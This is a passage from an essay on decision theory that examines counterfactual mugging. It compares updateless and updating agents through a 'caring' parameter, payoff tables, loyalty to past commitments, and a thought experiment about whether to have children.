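Some of the disagreement may be about what the agent values. When she sees tails, she rules out heads, and she might also stop caring what happens in that branch. On this reading, an updateless agent keeps caring about both branches as much as she did before the toss, while an updating agent cares only about the one she is in.

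There is then room for positions in between. Let c be how much the agent cares about the other branch, where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as the branch she is in. After tails, she scores paying in the original mugging as:

0.5 × c × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100

This is above zero when c is greater than 0.01. If the reward is only $101, c has to be greater than 100/101.

| How much she cares | Score for paying, $10,000 reward | Score for paying, $101 reward |
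|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | −50 | −50 |
| c = 0.5 | 2,450 | −24.75 |
| c = 1 | 4,950 | 0.50 |

The agent in the middle row pays when the reward is large and refuses when it is small. Someone who would pay only in the original case may care about heads in the same way.

Her concern could also fade with time. Suppose c starts at 1 and falls by 10% each week after the toss. With the $10,000 reward, she would still pay if the predictor waited 43 weeks to make its request, but not if it waited 44. With the $101 reward, she would pay only within about 16 hours of the toss, assuming her concern fades smoothly.

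An intermediate position doesn't remove the conflict over time. Before the toss, an agent who expects c to fall to 0.5 still values the $101 policy at 50 cents and would pay up to that amount to bind herself. With a fair coin, her earlier and later selves disagree whenever the ratio of request to reward is between c and 1. In the original mugging that ratio is 0.01, so the two selves agree at c = 0.5.

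Not everyone who updates will accept this description. DiGiovanni says in the comments on his article that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds, but he also denies that forming a belief means deciding how much to care about different worlds. He thinks he has learned from the evidence which worlds are real. On his view, c isn't a free choice of values, and an agent who sets it at 0.5 gives weight to something she knows didn't happen.

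The caring reading helps explain why arguments about average winnings persuade so few people. If an agent doesn't care about the heads branch, the $10,000 there gives her no reason to pay. If she does care, she can pay without being mistaken about the coin. But the reading doesn't specify how much she should care, and it gives no grounds for criticising an agent who picks a value of c to suit the occasion.

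### Keeping faith with an earlier self

On another reading, an agent who pays after tails does so out of a kind of loyalty to a plan. She agrees that refusing would be better for her now, but she acts as her earlier self would have committed her to act, like someone who gets up at six because they decided to the night before.

This makes updateless choice seem less strange, and for future cases it needs no unusual assumptions. An agent can resolve today to do whatever it would have been good to commit herself to. If she later meets a mugger, she will actually have made a commitment that both sides already agreed she should make. But a causal theorist will limit the resolution to forecasts made after the agent adopts it, because it can't influence earlier ones.

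The disputed agent never made any resolution. To apply this reading to her, we have to say that she should honour a commitment she would have made. In the $101 version, that commitment would have been worth only 50 cents. If making it had cost her anything more, even a dollar's worth of trouble, her earlier self wouldn't have bothered. The answer then depends on what we imagine commitments cost:

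| | $10,000 reward | $101 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment would have been free | Pay | Pay |
| Commitment would have cost $1 | Pay | Refuse |

An updateless agent doesn't face this complication. She pays in all four cases because she compares policies and ignores what it would have cost to bind herself to them.

Treating loyalty as one of the agent's ordinary values gives yet another result. Suppose she is asked to hand over $100. She refuses if breaking faith would lower her utility by 80 units and pays if it would lower it by 120, whether the reward is $101 or $10,000. The size of the reward matters only if she feels more strongly bound when her earlier self had more to gain. As with the hitchhiker who cares about keeping her word, adding loyalty to her values changes what she wants rather than how she should decide.

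It is also unclear which earlier self's beliefs she should act on. The commenter who debated DiGiovanni imagined someone who resolves to become updateless relative to today's beliefs once he has finished thinking the matter through. He may then realise that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and he could decide to act on his beliefs at fifteen instead. DiGiovanni answered that this would correct a mistake only from the fifteen-year-old's perspective, which he no longer holds. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have been able to permanently set their views.

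The policy of having children looks better to the man deciding whether to have them only if he judges it as though his own existence were uncertain. He was never in that position, so he has no earlier self who would have favoured the policy for that reason, and loyalty to his past can't give him a reason to follow it. If he ought to follow it, the reason has to be that policies should be judged by the prior, whether or not anyone ever held it.
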